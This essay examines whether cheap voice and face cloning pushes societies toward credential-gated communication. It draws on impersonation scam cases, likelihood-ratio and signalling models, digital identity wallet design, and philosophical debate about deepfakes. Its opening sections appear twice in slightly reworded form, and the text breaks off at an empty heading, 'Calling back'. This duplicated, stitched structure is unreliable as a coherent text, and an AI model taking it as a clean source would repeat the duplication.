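# Does cheap impersonation push societies toward credential-gated communication, and at what cost?

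## What a voice or face proves, and what a credential proves

Impersonation means passing as a particular real person. Doing this by voice or live video used to take rare talent, but software can now copy a voice or face from a short recording for almost no money. Hearing or seeing someone at a distance is therefore weaker evidence of who they are. One response is to rely on credentials instead. A credential is a statement about a person that an issuer, such as a state, company or employer, vouches for and that others can check. Communication is credential-gated when a person must present a credential before anyone will listen to them, believe them or let them in. People dispute how far cheap impersonation pushes societies toward credential-gated communication, and what is lost as a result.

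### A call in a daughter's voice

In July 2025 Sharon Brightwell, who lives outside Tampa, Florida, answered the phone and heard what sounded like her daughter crying. The caller said she had hit a pregnant woman while texting at the wheel. A man then came on as the daughter's attorney and asked for $15,000 in cash for bail. Brightwell withdrew the money, put it in a box and gave it to a driver who came to the house. According to The Independent's *Woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter’s voice*, the daughter was in a nearby suburb at the time, and the scam was exposed when she used her lunch break to text her son, who was with Brightwell.

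Brightwell could judge the call by its voice, the number on the screen, its content and its timing. The voice convinced her ("I know my daughter's cry"), though detectives had not publicly confirmed that anyone used AI, as FOX 13 News noted in *Dover woman loses $15K after scammers used artificial intelligence to impersonate daughter*. The two accounts conflict on the number. The Independent reports that the call appeared to come from the daughter's own phone, while FOX 13 reports that it came from a different one, with the excuse that the authorities had confiscated hers. Either would have worked. Stop Fraud Colorado, a state government site, warns that a caller can easily make a relative's number appear. As for timing, the US Federal Trade Commission's *Examples of Family Emergency Scams* lists what these calls have in common, which is urgency, secrecy, and pressure to pay before checking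 whether there is an emergency.

The caller controls all four cues and can use one to make up for another, so they aren't four separate checks. A wrong number ought to count against the caller, but he can explain it with the story of the confiscated phone. In a newer case that Arshad (2026) describes in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, the number was unknown. A Californian mother heard what sounded like her daughter in a panic, followed a supposed kidnapper's orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico. Then she rang her daughter, who had been at work the whole time.

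Faces can mislead in the same way. Arshad also recounts how a finance worker in Hong Kong suspected a phishing attempt in 2024 but dropped his doubts after joining a video call where he saw and heard people he took for colleagues. Everyone else on the call was fake, and he paid out about $25.6 million.

### Why a voice counted as evidence

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, review decades of forensic work and conclude that nobody has shown that each person has a unique and stable vocal pattern. One speaker's voice varies from day to day, and different speakers' voices overlap. A familiar voice was still good evidence of who was speaking, because few strangers could produce it. Mimics can change some features of their speech, but anatomy, long habit and language background keep others fixed.

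That obstacle has mostly gone. The security firm McAfee cloned a voice from three seconds of speech and, by its own measure, achieved an 85% match. Arshad writes that when Consumer Reports assessed six voice-cloning products in March 2025, users of four of them only had to tick a box saying they had the legal right to clone the voice.

Forensic examiners express the strength of such evidence as a likelihood ratio. For the phone call it is:

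likelihood ratio = P(voice sounds like her, if she is calling) ÷ P(voice sounds like her, if someone else is calling)

A ratio of 1 means the voice is no evidence either way about who is speaking. To get the odds that the daughter is on the line, the listener multiplies the ratio by the odds before taking the voice into account. Yang and colleagues warn against mistaking the ratio itself for the probability that she is on the line.

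Some invented figures show the effect. Suppose that one in five urgent calls for money from a "daughter" really comes from her, so the starting odds are 1 to 4. Suppose she sounds like herself 95% of the time, bad lines and sobbing accounting for the rest. An impostor without software manages the voice 1% of the time, and an impostor with a clone 80% of the time. (That last figure is near the rate at which listeners in one experiment that Yang and colleagues cite took clone and original for the same speaker.)

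| Impostors who use a clone | Likelihood ratio | Chance that it is the daughter, given the voice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 96% |
| One in ten | about 11 | 73% |
| All | about 1.2 | 23% |

In the bottom row, hearing the voice raises the listener's confidence that the caller is genuine only from 20% to 23%, which is of little use. I think the middle row matters more to anyone who expects the change to be gradual, because the ratio has already fallen by almost nine-tenths when only one impostor in ten uses a clone. A voice that sounds wrong still counts against the caller, though less heavily than before. These calculations also leave out that the starting odds will get worse if cloning makes fraud cheaper and fraudulent calls multiply.

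## What a voice or face proves, and what a credential proves

Impersonation means passing as a particular real person. Doing this by voice or live video used to take rare talent. Software can now copy a voice or face from a short recording for next to nothing, so hearing or seeing someone at a distance is weaker evidence of who they are. One response is to rely instead on credentials, which are statements about a person that an issuer (such as a state, company or employer) vouches for and others can check. Communication is credential-gated when a person must present a credential before anyone will listen to them, believe them or let them in. There is dispute over how far cheap impersonation pushes societies toward such gates and what people lose because of them.

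### A call in a daughter's voice

In July 2025 Sharon Brightwell, who lives outside Tampa, Florida, answered the phone and heard what sounded like her daughter crying. The caller said she had hit a pregnant woman while texting and driving. A man claiming to be the daughter's attorney then asked for $15,000 in cash for bail. Brightwell withdrew the money, put it in a box and gave it to a driver who came to the house. The Independent reported in *Woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter’s voice* that the daughter was in a nearby suburb at the time, and that her lunch-break text to her own son, who was with Brightwell, exposed the fraud.

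Brightwell had four things to go on: the voice, the number on the screen, the content of the call and its timing. The voice convinced her ("I know my daughter's cry"), though FOX 13 News noted in *Dover woman loses $15K after scammers used artificial intelligence to impersonate daughter* that detectives had not publicly confirmed that anyone used AI. The two accounts conflict on the number. The Independent reports that the call appeared to come from the daughter's own phone, while FOX 13 reports that it came from a different one, with the excuse that the authorities had confiscated hers. Either could have deceived her, and Stop Fraud Colorado, a state government site, warns that a caller can easily make a relative's number appear. As for timing, the US Federal Trade Commission's *Examples of Family Emergency Scams* lists the common features of these calls as urgency, secrecy and pressure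 to pay before checking whether there is an emergency.

The caller controls all four cues and can use one to explain away a problem with another, so they aren't separate checks. A wrong number should make the listener suspicious, but the story about the confiscated phone explains it. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a newer case in which the number was unknown. A Californian mother heard what sounded like her daughter in a panic, followed a supposed kidnapper's orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico before she called her daughter, who had been at work the whole time.

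Faces can mislead in the same way. Arshad also recounts a 2024 case in which a finance worker in Hong Kong suspected a phishing attempt, then joined a video call on which everyone else was fake. He saw and heard people he took for colleagues, dropped his doubts and paid out about $25.6 million.

### Why a voice counted as evidence

*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews decades of forensic work and finds no support for the idea that each person has a unique and stable vocal pattern. One person's voice varies from day to day, and different people's voices overlap. A familiar voice was still good evidence of who was speaking, because few strangers could produce it. Mimics can change some features of their speech, but anatomy, long habit and language background keep them from changing others.

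The difficulty of imitating a voice has mostly gone. The security firm McAfee cloned a voice from three seconds of speech, with an 85% match to the speaker by its own measure. Arshad writes that four of the six cloning products Consumer Reports assessed in March 2025 required users only to tick a box confirming they had the legal right to clone the voice.

Forensic examiners express the strength of such evidence as a likelihood ratio. For the phone call it is:

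likelihood ratio = P(voice sounds like her, if she is calling) ÷ P(voice sounds like her, if someone else is calling)

A ratio of 1 means that the voice is no evidence either way about who is calling. Yang and colleagues warn against confusing the ratio with the probability that the daughter is on the line. To get the odds that she is, the listener multiplies the ratio by the odds before taking the voice into account.

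Some invented figures show the effect. Suppose that one in five urgent calls for money from a "daughter" really comes from her, so the starting odds are 1 to 4. Suppose she sounds like herself 95% of the time, bad lines and sobbing accounting for the rest. An impostor without software manages the voice 1% of the time, and an impostor with a clone 80% of the time. (That last figure is near the rate at which listeners in one experiment, which Yang and colleagues cite, took clone and original for the same speaker.)

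| Impostors who use a clone | Likelihood ratio | Chance that it is the daughter, given the voice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 96% |
| One in ten | about 11 | 73% |
| All | about 1.2 | 23% |

In the bottom row, hearing the voice raises the listener's confidence that the caller is genuine only from 20% to 23%. The ratio has already fallen by almost nine-tenths when just one in ten impostors uses a clone. A voice that sounds wrong still counts against the caller, though less heavily than it did before cloning. The calculation also leaves out that the starting odds get worse if cloning makes fraud cheaper and fraudulent calls multiply.

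A credential is meant to make it unlikely again that an impostor will pass, by requiring something an impostor cannot easily produce. There are several things a recipient might want to verify, and a credential helps only with those it covers.

### Four questions that people run together

*Is this a person?* The *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a natural person as a real-life human being, "not synthetic or artificial". *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that proves only that its holder is a person. Each issuer gives a person at most one, and the holder can use it without revealing who they are. It would not have helped Brightwell, because the driver who collected her box was a person and could have held one.

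*Is it this particular person?* Brightwell needed to know this, and a voice seemed enough to settle it. Official checks usually answer the question by linking the living person to a name in someone's records.

*Does the person have some attribute?* The man on the phone claimed an attribute when he said he was an attorney. Online, the most common example is age. Cooper (2013) points out in *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* that a service that only has to check someone's age may not need their name or date of birth.

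*Did the message come from this device or account?* NIST calls this check authentication. The claimant proves possession and control of something that belongs with the account, such as a password or a cryptographic key. This can be very strong evidence about the account but little evidence of who is using it. A thief with the daughter's unlocked phone would pass the test, while the daughter would fail it if she called from a borrowed phone.

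### The life of a credential

*Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.1* (Alkhraishi, Andrieu and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from the web standards body W3C, describes three roles. An issuer creates the credential, a holder carries it and a verifier checks it. For example, a university issues a degree certificate, a graduate holds it and an employer verifies it.

A credential begins with enrolment, when the issuer establishes who someone is. Under NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the applicant supplies evidence, and the issuer aims at one of three levels of assurance. It has to single out one individual from the population it serves, confirm that the documents are genuine, and confirm that they belong to the applicant. So the issuer normally learns who the person is, even if no verifier ever does. Enrolment is also the first point at which people can be refused, because their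 papers are missing or do not match. NIST provides for trusted referees, trained staff who can use their judgment when applicants cannot meet the usual requirements. Remote enrolment by video is somewhat circular, because the issuer is relying on a face at a distance, and NIST lists forged video among the known attacks.

The holder then stores the credential, increasingly in an identity wallet, which is usually a phone app. *TechDispatch #3/2025* (2025), a briefing by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), also describes wallets that keep credentials on a smart card or encrypted in the cloud. Anyone who gets into the wallet gets credentials that cover much of its owner's life.

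The holder shows a verifier some or all of the wallet's contents. Alkhraishi and colleagues' design lets the holder combine several credentials or leave out irrelevant claims. Whether this protects the holder depends on what verifiers demand. If a shop needs only a customer's age but insists on a name, it learns who the customer is.

The verifier first checks that a recognised issuer signed the credential, that nobody has altered it, that it is within its valid dates and that the issuer has not withdrawn it. The verifier then checks that the person presenting the credential is the person it describes. Alkhraishi and colleagues compare this second step to a police officer holding a driving licence up against the driver's face. Online, the holder's device can answer a cryptographic challenge instead, but this again leaves open who is holding the device.

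If either half of the check fails, the verifier refuses the credential. Checking can also allow tracking. The EDPS warns that if the verifier has to contact the issuer each time, the issuer can see everywhere a person uses the credential and build a profile. Wallets can avoid this contact because the credential carries the issuer's signature, but they don't by themselves stop two verifiers from comparing records and working out that they have met the same holder. A design that prevents this is called unlinkable, and Cooper notes that it typically needs both the issuer and the verifier to cooperate. Systems that tell verifiers whom to trust can also expose a person's activity. GovStack's *Architecture Considerations for the Wallet* advises against a central lookup every time a credential is presented, because the lookup's operator could reconstruct which services a person visits.

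A credential stops being valid when it reaches an expiry date set in advance or when the issuer revokes it. To revoke it, the issuer changes an entry on a published status list, which requires no access to the holder's phone. Verifiers that consult the list refuse the credential from then on.

When someone loses a phone, revoking the identity credential in its wallet takes several steps. *Revocation chaining*, a guide from the wallet vendor iGrant.io, describes them under version 2.9.0 of the EU's wallet framework, which version 3.0.0 has since replaced. The owner reports the loss to the wallet provider, which cannot see the credential and so revokes the wallet itself. The credential's issuer must check the wallet's status at least once every 24 hours and revoke the credential if the wallet has been revoked. Verifiers check only the credential, so a thief who can unlock the phone may be able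 to use the credential for most of a day. The owner has nothing to present until an issuer grants a replacement. According to Italy's wallet documentation, *Wallet Instance Lifecycle*, revoking the core identity credential may also affect other credentials that issuers granted based on it. People can also lose a credential while they still have their phone, because the wallet provider revokes every wallet that uses a type of secure hardware found to be compromised.

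### Anonymous, pseudonymous, confidential

These words describe different protections, and a system can offer one without the others. In Cooper's definitions, a person is anonymous when an observer cannot pick them out from a set of people who look alike to that observer. Anonymity is always relative to an observer, so a caller who withholds their number may be anonymous to whoever answers but known to the phone company. It also depends on the size of the set, and a caller who could be any of three people has little anonymity.

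A pseudonym is a lasting name with no public tie to a legal identity. Readers can recognise the same author from one post to the next and judge them by their reputation without knowing who they are. This continuity also weakens the pseudonym's protection. Cooper observes that a pseudonym protects its owner better when they use it less often and in fewer contexts.

A message's contents are confidential if only the intended recipient can read them, and the sender's identity is confidential if only the recipient can tell who is writing. A daughter who sends her mother an encrypted message has confidentiality but no anonymity, and she doesn't want any. Credentials can easily coexist with confidentiality, but whether they can coexist with anonymity depends on their design.

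### From a badge to a ban

Gating comes in degrees. In the mildest form, a service offers an optional badge to anyone who presents a credential and treats everyone else as before. A phone network might go further and show a warning on calls from unverified numbers, or a platform might rank unverified posts lower so that fewer people see them. Adler and colleagues' proposals include limits on how much activity each credential allows, and a forum that gives each holder a single verified account. A stricter service refuses calls or accounts to anyone without a credential. In the strictest form, the state forbids services to carry unverified speakers, for instance through a real-name rule that ties every account or phone line to a legal identity.

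Mild forms of credential gating do not necessarily stay mild, because the likelihood ratio for a missing badge changes as more honest callers get one. Suppose no impostor can get a badge. If one honest caller in ten has one, a missing badge is almost no evidence against a caller, because 90% of honest callers lack it too. Once 95% of honest callers have one, a missing badge cuts the odds that a caller is honest to a twentieth of what they were. People will then stop answering calls from the remaining 5%, even though the badge is still optional.

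Some people think cheap impersonation makes credentials unavoidable because any weaker evidence will lose its value. Others think callbacks to a known number, family passphrases and attention to context will be enough. Adler and colleagues argue that people should be able to prove they are real without revealing who they are. Still others oppose identity checks because anonymity protects people whom the checks would expose or silence.

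## The case that cheap impersonation makes credentials unavoidable

The argument starts with what people lose when recordings can no longer settle disputes. Most of what people know about public life comes from testimony, or other people's word. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, the philosopher Regina Rini (2020) argues that relying on testimony is reasonable partly because speakers know a recording might prove them wrong. Rini calls this role of recordings an epistemic backstop.

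Sometimes a recording corrects testimony directly. Richard Nixon and his aides denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up. Then he had to hand over a tape from June 1972 on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry, and he resigned within weeks. More often, in Rini's view, recordings improve testimony without being played, because anyone who might be within range of a phone has a reason to be accurate, even if they aren't especially honest.

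Rini mainly worries that people will come to distrust all recordings, including real ones. A damaging tape appears, its subject calls it a fake, and experts argue for weeks without settling the matter. After a few such episodes, recordings are just more testimony, "only as reliable as the reputation of their creator". Once the public knows that software can fake a video, a liar can dismiss a real one as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, call this advantage the liar's dividend. It grows as the public learns about fakes, so warning people about them also helps liars. Something similar happened in Gabon in late 2018, when President Ali Bongo, who had suffered a stroke months earlier, appeared in a video that some opponents said was machine-generated. Rini thinks the video was probably real, but the accusation contributed to an attempted coup.

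Testimony has survived a century of doctored photographs, but Rini replies that video has been the check on photographs, and nothing comparable checks video. The speed of faking matters too. In 2016 Donald Trump's campaign denied that its manager had grabbed a reporter's arm and said that no camera had caught it. Reporters then found two videos from different angles. These were convincing because nobody could have faked a matching pair overnight, which is no longer a safe assumption. Rini admits that the predicted consequences are speculative, and the philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote has replied that social practices, more than the recordings themselves, made recordings trustworthy.

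Rini describes a loss but does not call for credentials, ending with the worry that people used to recordings will struggle to relearn how to manage without them. The paper is mainly about public events, since most people don't expect anyone to record what they say at home. The case for credentials adds that if a recording or a call is only as trustworthy as its source, the receiver has to know the source, and a voice that anyone can copy no longer identifies it. Checking by other means takes effort, and *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) notes that it costs less to generate a fake than to authenticate a recording thoroughly. Credentials could make checking easy again.

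### When a receiver stops accepting unverified messages

A simple model shows how this could close a channel to people without credentials. It is an illustration, and all its numbers are assumptions. A receiver gets messages from senders it cannot verify. Acting on a genuine message gains the receiver b, acting on an impostor's message loses it L, and ignoring a message gains and loses nothing. If a share q of the messages come from impostors, the average result of accepting one is:

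(1 − q)b − qL

This is positive only if:

q < b ÷ (b + L)

| Unverified message | b | L | Highest share of impostors the receiver will accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk from an acquaintance | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Request for a small loan | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| Instruction to change a supplier's bank details | 1 | 999 | 0.1% |

A company would stop acting on unverified payment instructions if one in a thousand were false, while friends could keep chatting even if impostors were far more common. The model therefore predicts that as impostors multiply, credential requirements will appear first around money, access and authority, and will spread to other communication only if the share of impostors keeps rising.

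The ratio of L to b sets the threshold, and a fraudster can change how that ratio looks to the listener. Someone who believes their daughter is in jail puts an enormous value on helping her. If that value equals the possible loss, they will act even when half of such calls are false. In a bail scam, the cloned voice makes an impostor seem less likely, while the emergency story makes the listener willing to run a greater risk.

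The voice matters because q is the share of impostors among messages that have passed the receiver's free checks. In the invented figures for the call in a daughter's voice, the chance of a false caller was 4% when no impostor used a clone, so a listener with a threshold of 5% would have acted. Once one in ten impostors used a clone, the chance rose to 27% and the same listener should refuse, even though the number of fraudulent calls had not changed.

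Receivers also act on their estimate of the share of impostors, which may be wrong. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), a study of how people with different hearing abilities detect deepfakes, found that deaf and hard-of-hearing participants began with significantly higher estimates of how much media is manipulated. The study warns that frequent false alarms could lead people to dismiss authentic messages or doubt clinical instructions, though it did not observe this. If people overestimate how common cloning is, channels will close earlier than the real risk justifies.

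### How honest senders lose their audience

Credentials can close a channel even when the number of impostors does not increase. Suppose a receiver gets 1,000 messages, of which 10 come from impostors, so q is 1%. With a gain of b = 1 from each genuine message and a loss of L = 19 from each impostor's message, the receiver tolerates q up to 5%, so it accepts everything. It gains 990 from the genuine messages and loses 190 to the impostors, for a net gain of 800.

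Now suppose that 90% of the 990 genuine senders obtain a credential that no impostor can get. The receiver can safely accept those 891. The unverified pool now holds 99 genuine senders and 10 impostors. Because 9.2% of the pool is now impostors, the receiver refuses all of it, even though about ten in every eleven senders in it are genuine. The receiver turns those 99 away although they have done nothing different and there are no more impostors than before.

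Gating benefits the receiver, which now gains 891 instead of 800, but this calculation leaves out the senders. If being heard is worth 1 to each of the 99, they lose 99 in total, while the receiver's gain rises by only 91. The other 891 have also had to pay for their credentials. Gating can therefore benefit each receiver and still leave receivers and genuine senders, taken together, worse off.

The point at which the channel closes is easy to find. This receiver needs at least 19 genuine unverified senders for every impostor. With 10 impostors it needs 190, so it will put up with 800 of the 990 getting credentials, and one more tips it into refusing the rest. Extra impostors bring that point forward:

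| Impostors (alongside 990 genuine senders) | Genuine unverified senders needed | Share of genuine senders who can get credentials before the channel closes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 190 | 81% |
| 20 | 380 | 62% |
| 40 | 760 | 23% |
| 53 | 1,007 | None: the channel has already closed |

Cheap impersonation makes the case for credentials much stronger. With 10 impostors, a large majority must enrol before anyone else suffers, but with 40, the threshold falls below a quarter. With 53, the receiver refuses all unverified messages even if no credentials exist, so to be heard, a genuine sender must find some way to prove who they are.

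Economists call the underlying process unravelling. *Unraveling Privacy* (2011), by the law professor Scott Peppet, traces it to separate work by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom around 1980 and explains it with a crate of oranges. A buyer knows that a sealed crate holds at most 100 oranges. Sellers may keep quiet about the number but face stiff penalties for lying. A seller with 100 will say so, because the buyer would otherwise assume there were fewer. Buyers will then assume that any silent seller has at most 99, so the seller with 99 discloses too. The same reasoning applies down to the seller with one orange, so everyone discloses even though no law requires it.

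Peppet worries that personal information can unravel in the same way once people can verify it easily. Some car insurers already gave discounts to drivers who accepted a monitor in the car, and Peppet asks how long it will be before refusing one looks like an admission of bad driving. Giving people control over their own data does little to help, because the pressure leads them to hand it over themselves. An executive at a company installing iris scanners in León, Mexico, expected to benefit from this pressure. Convicted criminals had to enrol, others would join for convenience, and opting out, the executive said, "actually puts more of a flag on you". This was a sales forecast, not evidence of what happened in León.

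A seller who stays silent about a crate of oranges has fewer oranges in it, but a sender without a credential may have an old phone, no papers or a reason to stay anonymous. The receiver's inference is wrong about most of the people in the unverified pool, even though it is right about the pool as a whole.

Chesney and Citron apply Peppet's argument to impersonation from the victim's side. When anyone can fake a video of a politician taking a bribe, the politician needs an alibi. They predict that companies will sell continuous, tamper-proof logs of where customers were and what they did. They doubt that many individuals would want this, but think employers may require it of some staff, and that people who refuse will then look as if they have something to hide. They urge caution about the idea. Such logging goes well beyond showing a credential at the start of a call, since it records people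 constantly in case someone fakes a video of them.

### What a credential must cost an impostor

The example assumed that impostors cannot get credentials. A market without credentials helps show what that requires. In George Akerlof's "market for lemons", used-car buyers cannot tell good cars from bad, so they offer an average price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and withdraw, which lowers the average quality and then the price again. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies this to AI agents that advertise skills to one another. An agent that has paid to become reliable publishes the same advertisement as one that merely claims to be reliable, and earns no more.

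The same can happen with messages. With 40 impostors and 990 genuine senders, impostors make up 3.9% of the total, and the receiver in the example still listens. But suspicious receivers are tiresome to deal with. If 240 genuine senders give up and find another way to reach people, the impostors' share passes 5% and the receiver stops listening to the 750 genuine senders who stayed.

Michael Spence's work on job markets supplied a remedy. *Signaling to Experts* summarises the standard version, in which education teaches workers nothing useful but is harder for the less productive ones, so employers can learn something from who has it. What makes the signal informative is the difference in cost. A credential separates genuine senders from impostors if two things hold:

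cost to an impostor > what acceptance is worth to the impostor

cost to a genuine sender < what acceptance is worth to the genuine sender

Mittal's first condition is c > g, where g is the gain from one false claim and c is the total cost of keeping it up, including later losses from being found out.

A flat fee may fail this test. Suppose an accepted call is worth $5 to an honest caller and $15 on average to a fraudster. A fee high enough to deter the fraudster would be well above the $5 at which the honest caller stops calling. The burden has to fall mainly on impostors, for instance because they would need forged papers or would leave evidence for the police.

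*How online misinformation works* (Marsili, 2025) distinguishes signals kept honest by the difficulty of producing them from signals kept honest by punishment for misuse. A peacock's tail takes so many resources to grow that a weak bird cannot produce one. Some sparrows have plumage that signals dominance and is easy to grow, but other birds attack a sparrow whose plumage turns out to be misleading. Credentials can work in either way, since strict enrolment makes a false one hard to get and a link to a legal identity makes misuse dangerous.

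The risk of being traced may deter impersonators more than the price does. According to *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Indian fact-checkers saw people use ElevenLabs' software less for voice clones after the company began charging $1 a month. The paper attributes this to payment tying users to an identified account. The evidence is only what fact-checkers noticed, and some users may simply have moved to free tools. But a dollar is no obstacle to a fraudster, so if the explanation is right, the risk of being traced put people off. The identity check also applied to people making voice clones, so people receiving calls didn't have to ask callers to prove who they were.

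Fraudsters can also spread the cost of one credential over many calls. Suppose a false credential costs $200 and one accepted call in a thousand brings in $15,000, an average of $15 a call. On average, the fraudster recovers the cost by the fourteenth call. To keep impostors out, the issuer must revoke the credential before then, limit how many calls each credential can be used for, or make false ones far more expensive. Honest people can spread the cost too, but those who seldom need to reach a stranger have few calls to spread it over, so they are the most likely to go without a credential and end up among the 99.

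### Where the argument can fail

The argument is weakest in explaining why anyone would get the first 800 credentials. With fewer than that, the receiver in the original example accepts everybody, so there is no reason to get one. With more, the receiver ignores unverified senders, and almost everyone has a reason to get one. Both situations are stable. In the crate of oranges example, by contrast, each seller who discloses gets a better price immediately, so the process starts by itself. With only 10 impostors, something outside the model has to move people past the tipping point, such as a legal requirement, an employer's policy, or a credential that people already hold for other purposes. Evidence is needed to determine how much of actual adoption is due to impersonation.

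With 53 impostors, the open situation is no longer stable, which is the best argument that cheap impersonation makes credentials unavoidable. Even then, credentials are only one possible result. If few receivers know how to check a credential, senders have little reason to obtain one, and both sides may abandon the channel, as people who no longer answer calls from unknown numbers already have.

The model also leaves out the ways a receiver can check an unverified message in practice. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) lists organisational records, callbacks, shared knowledge and challenges that the other party must answer. Suppose the receiver calls back all 109 unverified senders and catches nine of the ten impostors. The receiver gains 99 from the genuine senders and loses 19 to the remaining impostor. That leaves 80, so the channel stays open as long as the effort of each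 callback is worth less than 0.73, or about three-quarters of the value of a genuine message. A mother can easily meet that condition by ringing her daughter. It is much harder to meet with a stranger, because the receiver has no known number to call and no shared history to draw on. The case for credentials is therefore much stronger between strangers than within families or among colleagues.

Suppose five of the ten impostors get credentials, perhaps by renting them from real people. The unverified pool now has 99 genuine senders and five impostors, so impostors make up 4.8% of it and the receiver starts accepting its messages again. The 99 regain their audience, but the receiver loses 190 to impostors, as it did at the beginning, and 891 genuine senders have paid for credentials that protect nobody. Losses could grow further if receivers trusted credential holders with larger sums, because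 each impostor with a credential would then do more damage.

A receiver that relies on credentials also relies on whoever issues them. Mittal considers the objection that attestation only moves the problem of trust from the agent to the party vouching for it. He answers that an attester should publish a test that others can repeat, so that they can catch it cheating, and that callers who trust no attester can still run their own tests. This is harder to do for identity, because outsiders cannot repeat an enrolment without seeing the applicant and their documents. Mittal concedes that when a check is hard to repeat, attestation again comes close to resting on authority alone.

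Some receivers have good reason to keep listening to unknown people. A newspaper that values a genuine tip at 10 instead of 1, with the same possible loss of 19, will tolerate up to 34% impostors, so it has no reason to close its tip line at 9.2%. It may also be able to judge the tip by its content. In the usual version of Spence's model, employers see only the public signal, but *Signaling to Experts* extends the model to employers who differ in how well they can assess workers directly. Similarly, a reporter who can check a leaked document against other records depends less on knowing who sent it than an ordinary reader who sees it on social media and can't check it. Chesney and Citron note that when platforms promote verified sources, anonymous speakers become harder to hear.

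Not everyone ends up disclosing, even where disclosure is easy. Peppet describes a study of American college applicants who could choose whether to submit their SAT scores. Those with the highest scores did, but Black and female applicants were more likely to withhold even respectable scores. The researchers suggested that a shared belief that the test was biased had made withholding acceptable. A similar norm could protect people who decline to identify themselves. Silence also does little damage while credentials are rare, as with the missing badge. Peppet does not expect either protection to last, because norms protect gossip and modesty better than information somebody will pay for, and proof keeps getting easier to provide.

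That leaves the law, and Peppet compares three kinds of rule. A "don't ask" rule forbids the receiver to demand information. It usually fails, because people with something good to show will volunteer it. If employers may not ask women whether they plan to have children, women who don't can still say so, and employers will draw conclusions about the rest. A "don't tell" rule would stop people from volunteering facts about themselves, but such a ban would be strange and, in the United States, probably unconstitutional. "Don't use" rules work best. A 2008 American law forbids health insurers to use genetic information, so customers have no reason to reveal a good test result and aren't penalized for keeping quiet.

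For communication, a rule of this kind would have to stop phone networks and platforms from treating unverified people worse, even with good statistical grounds for doing so. Such a rule would be hard to pass. Peppet expects opposition from people with favourable information, who are likely to include the powerful, the educated and the affluent. The rule would also leave in place the fraud losses that led receivers to want credentials. It could bind only companies and public bodies, because no workable law could make people answer calls from numbers they don't recognise.

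## The case that callbacks, passphrases and context will be enough

If callbacks take little effort, they can keep a channel open to people without credentials. Those who expect callbacks and similar habits to be enough also doubt that people trusted voices and recordings only because they were hard to fake, which is a premise of the case for credentials.

### Why people trusted recordings

Rini fears that deepfakes will reduce recordings to mere testimony, because viewers who once needed to trust only their own eyes will have to trust whoever made the video. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, replies that viewers have always also relied on a large group of people following shared rules.

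He takes this idea of "diffuse" reliance from the philosopher Sandy Goldberg. Someone who thinks "if that were true, I would have heard about it by now" is relying on newspapers, broadcasters and gossip in general, not on any one journalist. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, made and maintained it. People rely on news photographs in the same way. Altering one has long been easy, but the profession punishes it as misconduct.

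On this view, deepfakes make recordings somewhat less reliable but don't change the kind of evidence they are. People already misled others by editing videos or showing them out of context, and now more people will. To the objection that so many will do this that recordings become worthless, Habgood-Coote answers that altered photographs were once so common that anyone who thinks deepfakes are fatal ought to distrust recordings altogether. This answer is inadequate, because people may be able to rely on recordings at one rate of faking but not at a higher one. His stronger point is that testimony may never have needed an independent check, since people can compare sources with one another. As he told Marketplace in *Should we worry about deepfakes and an epistemic apocalypse* (2023), a viewer who sees a startling picture of a politician can look for other accounts of that politician's day.

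Habgood-Coote is also wary of purely technical remedies. He uses "technochauvinism" to mean the habit of recasting social problems as technical ones, overrating what machines can do and forgetting the people who run them. He argues that spending on deepfake detectors draws attention away from why people distrust the media, and that taking down free deepfake tools and removing the profit from deepfake pornography might be cheaper and more effective. He was writing about detectors, but the objection applies to credentials too, because an identity wallet won't do much to protect a company whose staff will change a supplier's bank details for anyone who sounds senior.

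Part of his case is now out of date. In 2023 he could describe most deepfakes as unconvincing, and good ones as the work of skilled people with large image sets and a lot of computing power. Cloning a voice now takes a few seconds of speech. His argument about norms does not depend on fakes being poor, but people now have to rely on those norms more. He wanted people to ask how to design better norms instead of whether deepfakes are bad, but he did not tell them not to worry.

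### Whether norms can reach a phone call

Harris argues in *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict* that a video's value as evidence depends mainly on its source. The same video is powerful evidence from a reputable news organisation but weak evidence from an anonymous account, however realistic it looks. Harris admits that audiences can distrust honest sources and trust dishonest ones.

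This works well for someone who switches on a news channel, because they have chosen the source. A mother who answers a ringing phone hasn't chosen the caller and needs to find out who it is. Professional norms don't help her much either, because a fraudster has no professional standing to lose, unlike a photojournalist, who can lose a career if caught faking a picture. For phone calls, the norms that matter are the ones receivers follow, such as a finance office's rule that nobody changes bank details without ringing the supplier first.

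Other philosophers disagree about how well trust will recover without new technology. *Deepfakes*, Cavedon-Taylor's survey of the debate, describes a hopeful argument by Paloma Atencia-Linares and Marc Artiga, who compare deepfakes to harmless snakes with the colours of venomous ones. If these mimics became too common, predators would ignore the colours and the mimics would gain nothing. Likewise, if fakes swamped real videos, people would ignore videos and faking them would become pointless. Cavedon-Taylor doubts that this will make deepfakes harmless, because people could have said the same about trolling in the early days of the internet, and trolls have only become more sophisticated. The argument is even less comforting for phone calls, because if nobody answered, fraudsters would give up, but a daughter in real trouble couldn't get through either.

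Cavedon-Taylor also describes a reply by Oliver Laas, who thinks people trust recording technology as well as the people using it. Deepfakes break that trust, and Laas would restore it with a tamper-proof record of each recording's history. This is close to the technical remedy Habgood-Coote warns against, and it would not help someone check whether a live call is really from their daughter.

### Calling back

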